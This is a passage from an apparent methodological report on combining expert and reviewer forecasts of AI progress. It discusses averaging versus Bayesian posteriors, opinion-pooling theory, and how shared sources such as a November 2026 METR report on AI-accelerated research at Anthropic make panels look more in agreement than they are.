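| General public | Much too slow | Their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, averaged well below 23% for the end of 2026. AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. |
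| AI experts | Too slow, but by less | In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem around 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | Events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. |

Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Todd's ranking is informal because the groups did not all answer the same questions. His own forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, although he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030.

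Giving company leaders the most weight on this evidence would be a mistake. They have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and people who always predict fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast. Most of the other groups' misses also share one cause, which is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Suppose a reviewer expected the old pace, and eight of ten benchmark results came in above that reviewer's 95% quantile. The classical model wrongly treats benchmark scores from the same year as independent, so it would count the reviewer's one mistake as eight and give a calibration score of about 1 in 40 million.

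Skill on one-year questions may not carry over to 2035. Next year's scores depend largely on trends people can already see, while scores in 2035 depend on whether those trends last, whether AI speeds up its own development, and what governments do. Small disagreements also grow over time. If one reviewer expects the length of tasks AI can do to double every five months and another expects every six, their forecasts differ by about a third after one year, which a noisy test might not detect, and by a factor of 12 after nine years.

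For questions about 2030 or 2035, equal weights are the better default. If every reviewer has answered at least ten varied test questions, the organiser can publish a performance-weighted result as well, using a rule fixed in advance. Weights that are only slightly unequal rarely change the result much. In the example with reviewers A to E, halving the weight of D, the sceptic, raises the combined probability of the event by the end of 2028 from 46% to 49%.

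### Weight per reviewer and weight per source

Weighting reviewers equally gives more weight to a source that several of them share. Suppose five reviewers all take a 70% probability from one report, and three others, each using separate evidence, say 40%, 30% and 20%. The equal-weight average is 55%, and the report has five eighths of the weight. If the organiser counted each source once, the average would be 40%.

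Counting a shared source only once can give it too little weight. If the five reviewers checked the report's data and chose it over several rivals, their agreement is some evidence that the report is good, but it adds almost nothing if they use the report because everyone has heard of it. The report should count for somewhere between one vote and five, and a later section explains how to adjust for the overlap.

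Performance weights can make the problem worse. If the report did well last year, its followers all have good records. Suppose those records give each follower twice the weight of each of the other three reviewers. The report's share of the total weight then rises from 63% to 77%, although its success is a single piece of evidence. Neither equal nor unequal weights can remove an error that everyone shares.

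Cooke notes that scientists on a panel usually have similar training and follow the same literature. AI reviewers can follow their sources even more closely. Dominus describes one AI model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Adding that model to a panel would do little more than give those prices extra weight.

The organiser can therefore favour a source without changing the weights, by choosing whom to invite. If the organiser invited two more experts who follow the report, seven of the ten forecasts would rely on it and the average would rise from 55% to 58%, with no new evidence.

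## Reading the average as a judgment, not a statistical posterior

In the last example, inviting two more followers of the same report changed the average but would not have changed a posterior. A posterior is the probability that follows from a stated prior and a stated model of how the evidence arose.

### What a posterior needs

For a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

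posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how likely the event seemed before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. If the prior is 50%, the prior odds are 1. A test result that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't raises the odds to 4, a probability of 80%.

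The organiser of a panel sees the reviewers' probabilities but not the evidence behind them. A Bayesian organiser can treat each stated probability as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and ask how likely reviewer A would be to say 80% if the event were coming and if it were not. The review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* covers both averaging and this approach, which it calls "supra Bayesian", and contrasts the two. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, gave the first such theory that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. It covers one expert or several, and can also be used to value consulting them.

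Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare the investigator to a surveyor who must draw one map from conflicting measurements. The investigator corrects for a forecaster's known errors. If it rains on only half of the days when a meteorologist forecasts a two-thirds chance of rain, the investigator should read "two thirds" as "one half". They also note that it makes no formal difference whether two estimates come from two people or from one person using two methods. The same holds for two runs of one AI model.

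The organiser therefore has to specify a prior, how accurate each reviewer is, whether each tends to be too high or too low, and how their errors depend on one another. Even in a simple model, a panel of five requires five typical errors, five biases and ten correlations, one for each pair of reviewers. A panel of 12 requires 12 typical errors, 12 biases and 66 correlations. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, note that someone who knew the whole structure could in principle infer the posterior, but that decision makers often don't know the structure.

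### Two reviewers who both say 80%

In the section on averaging, two reviewers each started at 50% and moved to 80% after seeing a clue with a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, the combined probability is 94% if they saw separate clues (odds of 1 × 4 × 4 = 16), but it stays at 80% if they saw the same clue, because that clue counts only once.

Most panels fall between these cases. If the reviewers share a report with a likelihood ratio of 2, and each also has private information with a ratio of 2, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the posterior is 89%. The average is 80% in all three cases.

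The geometric mean of odds also gives 80% every time. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so the geometric rule gives the belief of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average reviewer's. Someone who held two separate pieces of evidence would add their strengths instead of averaging them. According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Dietrich and List showed that shared information is a reason to use the geometric rule, while private information is a reason to multiply the forecasts.

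The posterior also depends on the reviewers' prior. In the table below, two reviewers with separate evidence both say 80%, and only their shared prior changes.

| Common prior | Likelihood ratio each reviewer found | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 98% |
| 50% | 4 | 94% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 64% |

In the last row, both reviewers found evidence against the event and lowered their forecasts from 90%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should go lower than either reviewer, to 64%.

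Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) point out in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that when the evidence is separate, the organiser needs only the common prior and the forecasts. But they also prove that if the organiser doesn't know the prior, then as the number of experts grows, no rule can guarantee to do much better than always answering 50%. This is a serious obstacle for questions about AI in 2035, because there is no agreed prior for a technology without close precedents.

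Sometimes the forecasts contain none of the evidence. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, two reviewers each see a different lamp. Each lamp is equally likely to be red or green, and the event happens only if the colours differ. Each reviewer can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. No formula can recover the answer from two forecasts of 50%, but anyone who read both reviewers' reasons would know it.

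Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measure how much the organiser's ignorance can worsen the combined forecast. For two experts with separate evidence, they found a formula based on log odds whose expected Brier score is never more than 0.0226 worse than that of someone who knows everything. If the experts' evidence may be related in any way, even the best rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

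Experts can also rule out possibilities instead of weighing clues. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) examines this case. For example, an event might have a prior of 40%, and two experts might each have ruled out a scenario in which it doesn't happen, where each scenario had a prior of 20%. Each expert's forecast is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%. If they ruled out different scenarios, the right answer is 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%. If they ruled out the same one, it is 50%. Seeing each other's forecasts may not help. If both experts wrongly believe that their information came from a single source, they will see that their forecasts match and stay at 50%.

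### Dates, accuracy and dependence

For dates, the organiser needs a model of the reviewers' errors. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) develops one for errors that follow bell curves and finds the combined distribution "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

Forecasters X and Y from the previous section show how sensitive the average can be. X typically misses by 6 months and Y by 12. X now forecasts the start of 2030 and Y the start of 2031. The organiser had no view of the date beforehand.

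| Error correlation | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Centre of the posterior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | Mid-March 2030 | 5.4 months |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | Start of January 2030 | 6.0 months |
| 0.8 | 133% | −33% | Start of September 2029 | 5.4 months |

The negative weight makes sense because, at a correlation of 0.8, X and Y usually err in the same direction and Y errs by more. Y's later date is therefore a sign that both are too late, so the best estimate is earlier than either forecast. The equal-weight average is centred on July 2030 whatever the correlation.

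The posterior also depends on the assumed shape of the errors. If two reviewers with separate evidence are centred on 2028 and 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year, bell-curve errors give a posterior centred on 2031 with a standard deviation of only 0.7 years, which few people would believe. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, recommends t-distributions, which look like bell curves but give large errors more probability. If the errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same two forecasts give a posterior with two humps, each about half a year from one reviewer's date.

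Morris later proposed a shortcut. *Combining Expert Judgments* shows that a decision maker who consults one calibrated expert should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale the result so that it sums to 100%. An organiser who starts at 60% (odds of 1.5) and hears 80% (odds of 4) from the expert would get odds of 6, or 86%. But if the organiser's 60% came from a report the expert also read, multiplying counts the report twice. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes this objection. The organiser has to allow for the overlap when calibrating the expert, which is the difficult task the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

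Organisers of AI panels have good reason to average forecasts instead of computing a posterior. Nobody has the track records needed to estimate 90 error rates, biases and correlations, and if an organiser made them up, the posterior would depend mostly on the made-up values. An average has no hidden settings, so it is a reasonable summary of the forecasts, but it is not a posterior.

### What happens when new evidence arrives

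One reviewer says 20% and another says 80%. Both then see a new test result and agree that its likelihood ratio is 4.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new result | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Each reviewer updates, then the organiser averages | 50% | 94% | 72% |
| The organiser averages, then updates the average | | | 80% |

The new result raises the first reviewer's odds from 0.25 to 1 and the second's from 4 to 16, which gives probabilities of 50% and 94%, with an average of 72%. Averaging the original forecasts first gives 50%, or odds of 1, which the new result raises to 4, or 80%. The answer depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the update, even though the reviewers agree about the evidence and the arithmetic is correct.

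A combining rule is "externally Bayesian" if it gives the same answer whether forecasts are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field by Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), presents a 1964 theorem by Madansky on when averaging meets this condition. For two people, it does so only if one of them gets all the weight, if they agree about how likely the new evidence was, or if they agree about how likely the event is given that evidence. The geometric mean of odds meets the condition. In the example, it gives 50% before the new result and 80% after it, whether the experts' forecasts are combined or updated first.

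Averaging has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after averaging. For reviewers A to E, the organiser gets 46% for 2027 and 2028 combined either by averaging each year's probabilities and adding the averages, or by adding each reviewer's two probabilities and averaging the sums. The geometric rule lacks this consistency when the organiser applies it to several answer boxes and rescales the results to 100%. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one forecaster gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, the other gives the reverse, and both give no rain 1/2. The rule gives "no rain" 51.5% if there are three boxes, but 50% if the only boxes are "rain" and "no rain".

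No formula has both properties unless it adopts one reviewer's opinion. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports this result and the reply by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek, who argued that a combined distribution is nobody's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. This is a fair defence of averaging, but it also means readers should not update a published average as if it were a well-informed person's belief.

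### The average as a mixture of rival models

The best defence of averaging treats each weight as the probability that a reviewer's model is right. Suppose each reviewer has a complete model of how AI will develop, exactly one model is right, and the organiser thinks each is equally likely to be right. The equal-weight average of their forecasts is then the organiser's own probability. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) traces the idea to Roberts, who combined two experts' models this way in 1965, much as statisticians now average over competing statistical models.

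On this reading, the order of averaging and updating no longer matters, because the weights change when evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, Fang thinks she probably lost, and the newspaper reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record and deserves more weight on today's race. By a theorem of Raiffa's, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence.

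In the example with forecasts of 20% and 80%, suppose the new test result has an 80% chance of appearing if the event is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The first reviewer gave the result a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and the second gave it 68%, so their weights change from 50% each to 32% and 68%. Their forecasts rise to 50% and 94%. The new average is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 94% = 80%, the same as updating the original average of 50%. The earlier figure was 72% because it kept the weights equal even though the second reviewer had predicted the evidence better.

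The passage of time has the same effect on an AI panel. If 2027 ends and no AI system has completed the year-long projects, reviewers A to E will have given that outcome probabilities of 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 75%. Their weights should then change from 20% each to 15%, 20%, 22.5%, 23.75% and 18.75%, which makes the chance that the event happens in 2028 32.5%. An organiser who let each reviewer update but kept the weights equal would report 34.6%, giving A too much influence after A's early forecast failed.

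The mixture reading fits better when reviewers hold rival theories than when each has private information (see the section on averaging). It also assigns no probability to every reviewer being wrong, and it counts a popular report's model once for every reviewer who follows it.

Averaging can also make events look related when every reviewer thinks they are unrelated. Suppose one reviewer gives each of two events a 20% chance, another gives each an 80% chance, and both think the events are unrelated. The first reviewer puts the chance of both events happening at 4% and the second puts it at 64%, which averages 34%. But the average for each event alone is 50%, and two unrelated events with that probability would both happen only 25% of the time. The averages therefore imply that the first event makes the second more likely, although both reviewers deny it. On the mixture reading this is correct,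 since the first event is evidence that the reviewer who gave the higher probabilities has the right model. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a more serious problem than the failure to be externally Bayesian, because a group that bets on such probabilities can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

### Philosophers for and against averaging

Philosophers mainly discuss averaging among "peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a well-known case from Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should now think the two answers equally likely. Elga's "equal weight view" generalizes this, on the grounds that a disagreement by itself is no evidence that you are the better judge.

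Kelly replies that the right response depends on all the evidence, including the strength of the original case. Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody should move halfway towards that opinion, and it is sensible to conclude that the colleague is not a peer. In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre propose a minimal test of what treating someone as an equal should commit a person to in practice, and show that equal weighting fails it.

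Christensen also described a case that is awkward for averaging. A doctor is 97% confident about a drug dose and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% confident in the same dose. The average is 96.5%, but the doctor should surely become more than 97% confident. This holds even if both read the same chart, because the colleague has checked the reasoning. So reviewers who share all their evidence can still add something, as long as they did not copy each other's analysis.

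Averaging can be written as Bayesian updating if the assumptions are chosen to fit. In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, Romeijn (2020) builds on a result by Genest and Schervish to show what a person must believe for the two to match. Before hearing a peer's forecast, they must expect it to equal their own on average, and they must treat it as fairly weak evidence. Someone who starts at 50% and gives a peer half the weight will move to 65% on hearing 80%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Even a forecast of 100% moves them only to 75%, a ratio of 3.

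Under some further assumptions, Romeijn shows that the weight equals the peer's chance of saying "yes" when the answer is yes, minus the chance of saying "yes" when it is no. For example, a peer who says "yes" 75% of the time when the answer is yes and 25% of the time when it is no gets a weight of one half. Organisers could measure these chances, but the result works cleanly only for two people and one question. With more people, the assumptions depend on the order in which someone hears the opinions.

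Averaging fares worse when the decision maker regards the others as experts who started from the same prior and then learned more. Romeijn reports a finding by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that the decision maker's own weight must then be zero or negative. Baccelli and Stewart argue that averaging is inconsistent with deferring to experts in this way, and that under some extra assumptions only the geometric rule is consistent with it. Steele's *Testimony as evidence* defends averaging against some of the Bayesian objections, but concludes that the defence requires "an extremely nuanced interpretation" of the weights.

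The defenders of averaging have the better case when people share the same evidence and may have made mistakes in reasoning, as in the restaurant example. But panels on AI usually recruit people because they know different things, and in that case the critics are right that averaging their forecasts leaves some of that knowledge unused.

### Ranges, panel size and risk models

A 90% credible interval is a range that contains 90% of a posterior's probability. An organiser can also find a range that contains 90% of the average's probability, but that range describes opinions, not data, and readers can't tell which kind they are looking at from the label alone. For example, *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for turning expert opinions into priors, has a chart that marks the "95% credible interval" of an expert's prior for the share of patients who will respond to a treatment. Statisticians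 do use the term for priors. But this prior has a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so it is about as narrow as results from 22 patients would justify, even though it includes no patient results.

The range may still be well calibrated. In Cooke's comparison of 49 panels, only two of the equal-weight averages failed the calibration test at the usual threshold. But those were past panels, mostly outside AI, and the organiser's method of calculating the range does not itself guarantee good calibration.

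Adding reviewers does not narrow the range the way adding data would. Suppose each reviewer's distribution has a standard deviation of three years, and the reviewers' central dates have a standard deviation of two. The averaged distribution then has a standard deviation of about 3.6 years, whether there are five reviewers or 500. If an analyst instead treated the dates as independent measurements, each with a typical error of three years, the combined error would be 16 months with five reviewers and seven weeks with 500, and no survey of opinion can predict AI progress that precisely. A later section estimates how many independent opinions a panel contains.

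These limits remain when an analyst puts the average into a risk model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) combines expert opinions into one distribution and feeds it into a network of linked probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting with expert judgment as the prior and updating it with data, such as results from testing a new model. The output is then a real posterior, but it can still be mostly opinion. Suppose a panel expects a safeguard to stop 80% of attacks, and the analyst gives this opinion the same weight as 20 tests, 16 of them successful. If the safeguard then stops only two of five attacks, the posterior is (16 + 2) / (20 + 5) = 72%, which is much closer to the panel's 80% than to the observed 40%.

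*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) is more cautious. It takes the mean and median of eight experts' estimates of how well a security measure works, with and without weighting by self-rated expertise. It then uses the lowest of these values until there are enough observations to narrow the posterior. This guards against optimism, but a deliberately low estimate is not what the experts believe either.

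Multiplying averages can cause larger errors. Suppose an attack needs three steps to succeed. One reviewer gives each step a 20% chance and another gives each 80%, and both treat the steps as independent. Their estimates for the whole attack are therefore 0.8% and 51%, which average 26%. If the analyst averages the reviewers' estimates for each step first, each step gets 50% and the whole attack gets 12.5%, less than half of 26%. As with the Swift Centre's timelines and delays, the analyst should combine each reviewer's numbers before averaging across reviewers.

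An expert's range also reflects uncertainty only within the bounds of the model, as Murray and colleagues state of the ranges they collect. If the model omits a kind of attack, the ranges do not widen to account for it. AI models can now write priors too. Jackson and colleagues cite work that found these priors informative but unreliable in some respects, and they doubt that a method tested on tasks such as clinical classification will carry over to the vaguer questions in AI risk.

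### How to word the result

The following report of the first section's example is misleading:

> A Bayesian analysis of five independent experts found a 46% probability that AI will do a year of engineering work by the end of 2028 (90% credible interval: 2027 to after 2030).

Nobody specified a prior or a model of the reviewers' errors, so there was no Bayesian analysis. Answering separately did not make the reviewers' evidence independent, and some of the reviewers may be AI systems. The word "found" suggests a measurement rather than a judgment. The sentence also misstates the event being forecast, which was completing at least half of a fixed set of software projects.

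A sound report of the same result takes a little more space:

> In December 2026, five reviewers separately estimated the chance that an AI system will complete at least half of these year-long software projects without help by the end of 2028. They answered 15%, 30%, 55%, 60% and 70%. The equal-weight average is 46%. It summarises their judgments and does not come from a statistical model. We have not corrected it for sources that the reviewers share.

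*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* follows Clemen and Winkler's *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (1999) in saying that a combined distribution represents "the current state of expert opinion". This is the right kind of description, but "the opinion of this panel" is safer for a panel of five.

If the reviewers' distributions barely overlap, the organiser should report the disagreement before the average. *bayprior* measures overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for distributions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones, and warns that combining distributions with a low coefficient can hide a real disagreement. The coefficient is 0.01 for distributions centred on 2028 and 2034 with standard deviations of one year, and 0.95 for distributions centred on 2030 and 2032 with standard deviations of three years. Elkin and Pettigrew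 also discuss giving a range of probabilities as the group's opinion, which here would be 15% to 70%.

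## Tracing the sources that reviewers share

An organiser needs to know which sources the reviewers share before correcting the average for that overlap. Comparing their reading lists can miss shared sources, because two reviewers can cite different documents that repeat the same number.

### How overlap enters a panel

Many AI forecasters extrapolate the same benchmark trend. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because of a new version of METR's test. According to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" (AI that a leading AI company would lay off all its software engineers rather than stop using for coding) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved about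 as far. A panel that included both forecasters would have two forecasts that depend on METR's trend.

Forecasters also borrow from each other. In August 2026, Kokotajlo had figures from Anthropic staff surveys suggesting that the extra coding speed engineers get from AI was doubling every 3.6 months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

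A market price reflects the opinions of everyone who has traded, possibly including other members of the panel. Nobody can trace it much further, but its date can help identify what influenced the traders. A price from the week after a famous report probably reflects that report, so a reviewer who cites the price probably shares a source with one who cites the report.

AI assistants and search engines are the hardest shared sources to trace. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from the company's figures on how much code they produce. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second human did. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user had Claude redraw one of METR's charts. Both disclosed that they used Claude, but many people don't, so a mistake that Claude tends to make could enter several forecasts without appearing in anyone's list of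 sources. Two reviewers who type the same question into the same search engine will also tend to read the same few pages.

An influential report can spread through all of these routes at once.

### The METR report of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on 5 November. The figures below, from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), compare the recent pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

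| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

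Five days later, the AI Futures Project published much earlier dates. The forecasters now focused on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecaster | August 2026 median for an Automated Coder | November 2026 forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Probably in 2027 |
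| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | Probably in 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | Probably in 2027 |

The two columns cover different milestones, so subtracting one date from the other would understate the change. In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. All of them therefore moved their forecasts by about a year or more. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI (AI at the level of top human experts) would arrive before 2028. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

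In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest of many sources for the change. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. In August the model's three methods, which used time horizons, coding speed and revenue, had produced similar dates for an Automated Coder, and the forecasters had taken this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. If METR is right, all three methods missed the same acceleration.

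### Why the new forecasts did not confirm the report

In August the three forecasters' medians were 26 months apart, but in November all three fell in the same year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also reported a strong update towards shorter timelines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the METR report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. These shifts may reflect a shared source, the METR report, rather than growing expert agreement that METR is right.

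But Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the redacted evidence, and the others were responding to the published report. They would have moved in the same direction if METR had made a mistake that outsiders could not detect. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, and thinks the report is three times as likely to appear if one will arrive then as if one won't. By Bayes' rule, the reader should move to 75%. If three forecasters then change their dates only because of the report, the reader should stay at 75%. Treating each change as equally strong new evidence would give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or about 99%.

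The reactions do carry a little information, because a forecaster who found a flaw could have left their forecast unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that many people were only catching up with what AI companies had already said. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks people are updating too quickly. These opinions about the report are useful, but nobody in this debate took a second, separate measurement of Anthropic's progress.

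Some of the apparent cross-checks also use the same material. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Todd, who extended a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated. Todd found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extends the same graph, and another is a simple model by Davidson, whose views had just shifted because of METR's report.

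METR's estimate of "about 2" is not fully independent of Anthropic's either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that document put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's scrutiny still adds something, since it could have found that the data did not support Anthropic's estimate.

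Sharing one number can also make a panel look too certain. Suppose five reviewers think the work left before a milestone would take 24, 30, 36, 42 and 48 months at the old pace. If they all assume that progress is now twice as fast, their forecasts are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 months, with an average of 18. If the true speed-up is 1.4, the same reasoning gives an average of about 26 months, later than any of the five forecasts. The spread of the forecasts reflects how much the reviewers disagree about the remaining work, but not how uncertain the shared speed-up is.

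### An earlier echo

Epoch AI faced the same problem several years ago in reviewing ten forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive, using figures mostly from around 2022. Its staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and averaged the five based on explicit models separately from the five based on people's overall judgment.

Among the models, half the weight went to "biological anchors", in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power human-like AI would need. Its median forecast was 2052. Most of the judgment-based forecasts were also linked to it.

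| Judgment-based forecast | Median | Weight | Link to biological anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2043 | 40% | Already incorporated it, according to a commenter |
| Metaculus users | 2039 | 23% | Already incorporated it, according to the same commenter |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 17% | Used an updated version of it |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 12% | Drew on several of the models and talked with Cotra |
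| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 2059 | 8% | None mentioned |

The commenter, replying to the copy of Epoch's review on the forum LessWrong, complained of a "severe echo chamber effect" and asked whether the weights allowed for it. The weights reflected trust in each forecast and did not account for overlap between them. If the commenter was right about the links, forecasts with 92% of the weight in this table had drawn on one model or on conversations with its creator. Epoch AI averaged the models and the personal judgments separately, partly because the judgments might use the models as inputs, but this did not remove the overlap among the judgments.

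Leaving out one source shows how much the average depends on it. With Epoch AI's rounded weights, the five models' average probability of transformative AI by 2050 was about 29% (the published average was 27%). Without biological anchors, the average of the other four would be about 11%.

The commenter wanted to put more weight on forecasts that didn't share these sources, such as one with a median after 2100 that was based mainly on how long AI research had gone without success. Given AI progress since then, moving toward that forecast now looks like a mistake. The commenter had a good point about overlap, but an independent forecast can still be worse than the others.

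### Sound evidence, wrong evidence and untested assumptions

Reviewers may agree because they share sound evidence, wrong evidence, or an untested assumption. If five reviewers all give answers close to 70%, the answers alone don't show which of these they share.

Sharing sound evidence helps a panel, which is why reviewers are given a common evidence pack. If METR's latest time-horizon measurement is correct, all five reviewers will make better forecasts by knowing it. The organiser only has to avoid presenting their agreement as five separate findings.

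Anthropic's staff surveys may be an example of wrong evidence. In April 2026 the typical respondent said AI made coding four times as fast. A METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low because the people who benefited most from AI were less likely to take part. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

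The choice between these figures matters a great deal in the AI Futures Project's simplest model, where an Automated Coder arrives when AI makes coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) therefore has to reach 19, and Kokotajlo assumes it doubles every five months.

| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 |
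| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times (top of METR's measured range) | 6.6 | May 2029 |

Five reviewers who trusted the survey would all say September 2027. If the METR study was right, they would all be about 20 months too early.

An untested assumption that reviewers share is harder to notice because they rarely cite a source for it. Tadepalli argues that the AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as one more stage of AI research. People who expect slower progress often dispute this step because they think AI will need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report cannot settle the dispute. If five reviewers all treat the step as more AI research, even perfect evidence about Anthropic's research will not show whether their dates for TED-AI are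 right.

To tell these cases apart, the organiser can ask whether anyone else has measured the same thing and how accurate the source's earlier figures were. For an assumption, it is better to ask each reviewer what they would need to observe to drop it. If nobody can answer, the organiser should list the assumption next to the forecast.

### How to do a source audit

A source audit is a record of what each reviewer relied on and where that material came from.

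1. The organiser collects each reviewer's list of documents, datasets, forecasts, prices and AI tools, ideally submitted with the answers.
2. The organiser traces each item to its origin, meaning the measurement, survey or argument that first produced the number the reviewer used. A news story usually leads to a report, and the report may lead to a company's data.
3. The organiser makes a table of reviewers against origins.
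4. The reviewers answer the most important questions again with one origin set aside.

Suppose reviewers A to E, who forecast the year-long software projects in the first section, submit the following lists. The documents are real but the lists are invented.

| Reviewer | Documents cited |
|---|---|
| A | Lifland and colleagues' November update; Cotra's essay |
| B | METR's assessment of Anthropic; METR's web page on time horizons |
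| C | An Associated Press story on METR's assessment; Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update |
| D | Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers; Alexander's essay on the surveys |
| E | METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report; Davidson's essay; Kwa's note |

No two reviewers cite the same document, but the eleven documents on their lists have three main origins. The Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports METR's estimate. METR published the other document on Reviewer E's list, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as its main assessment, using the same private access. Kwa used code figures that Anthropic had made public.

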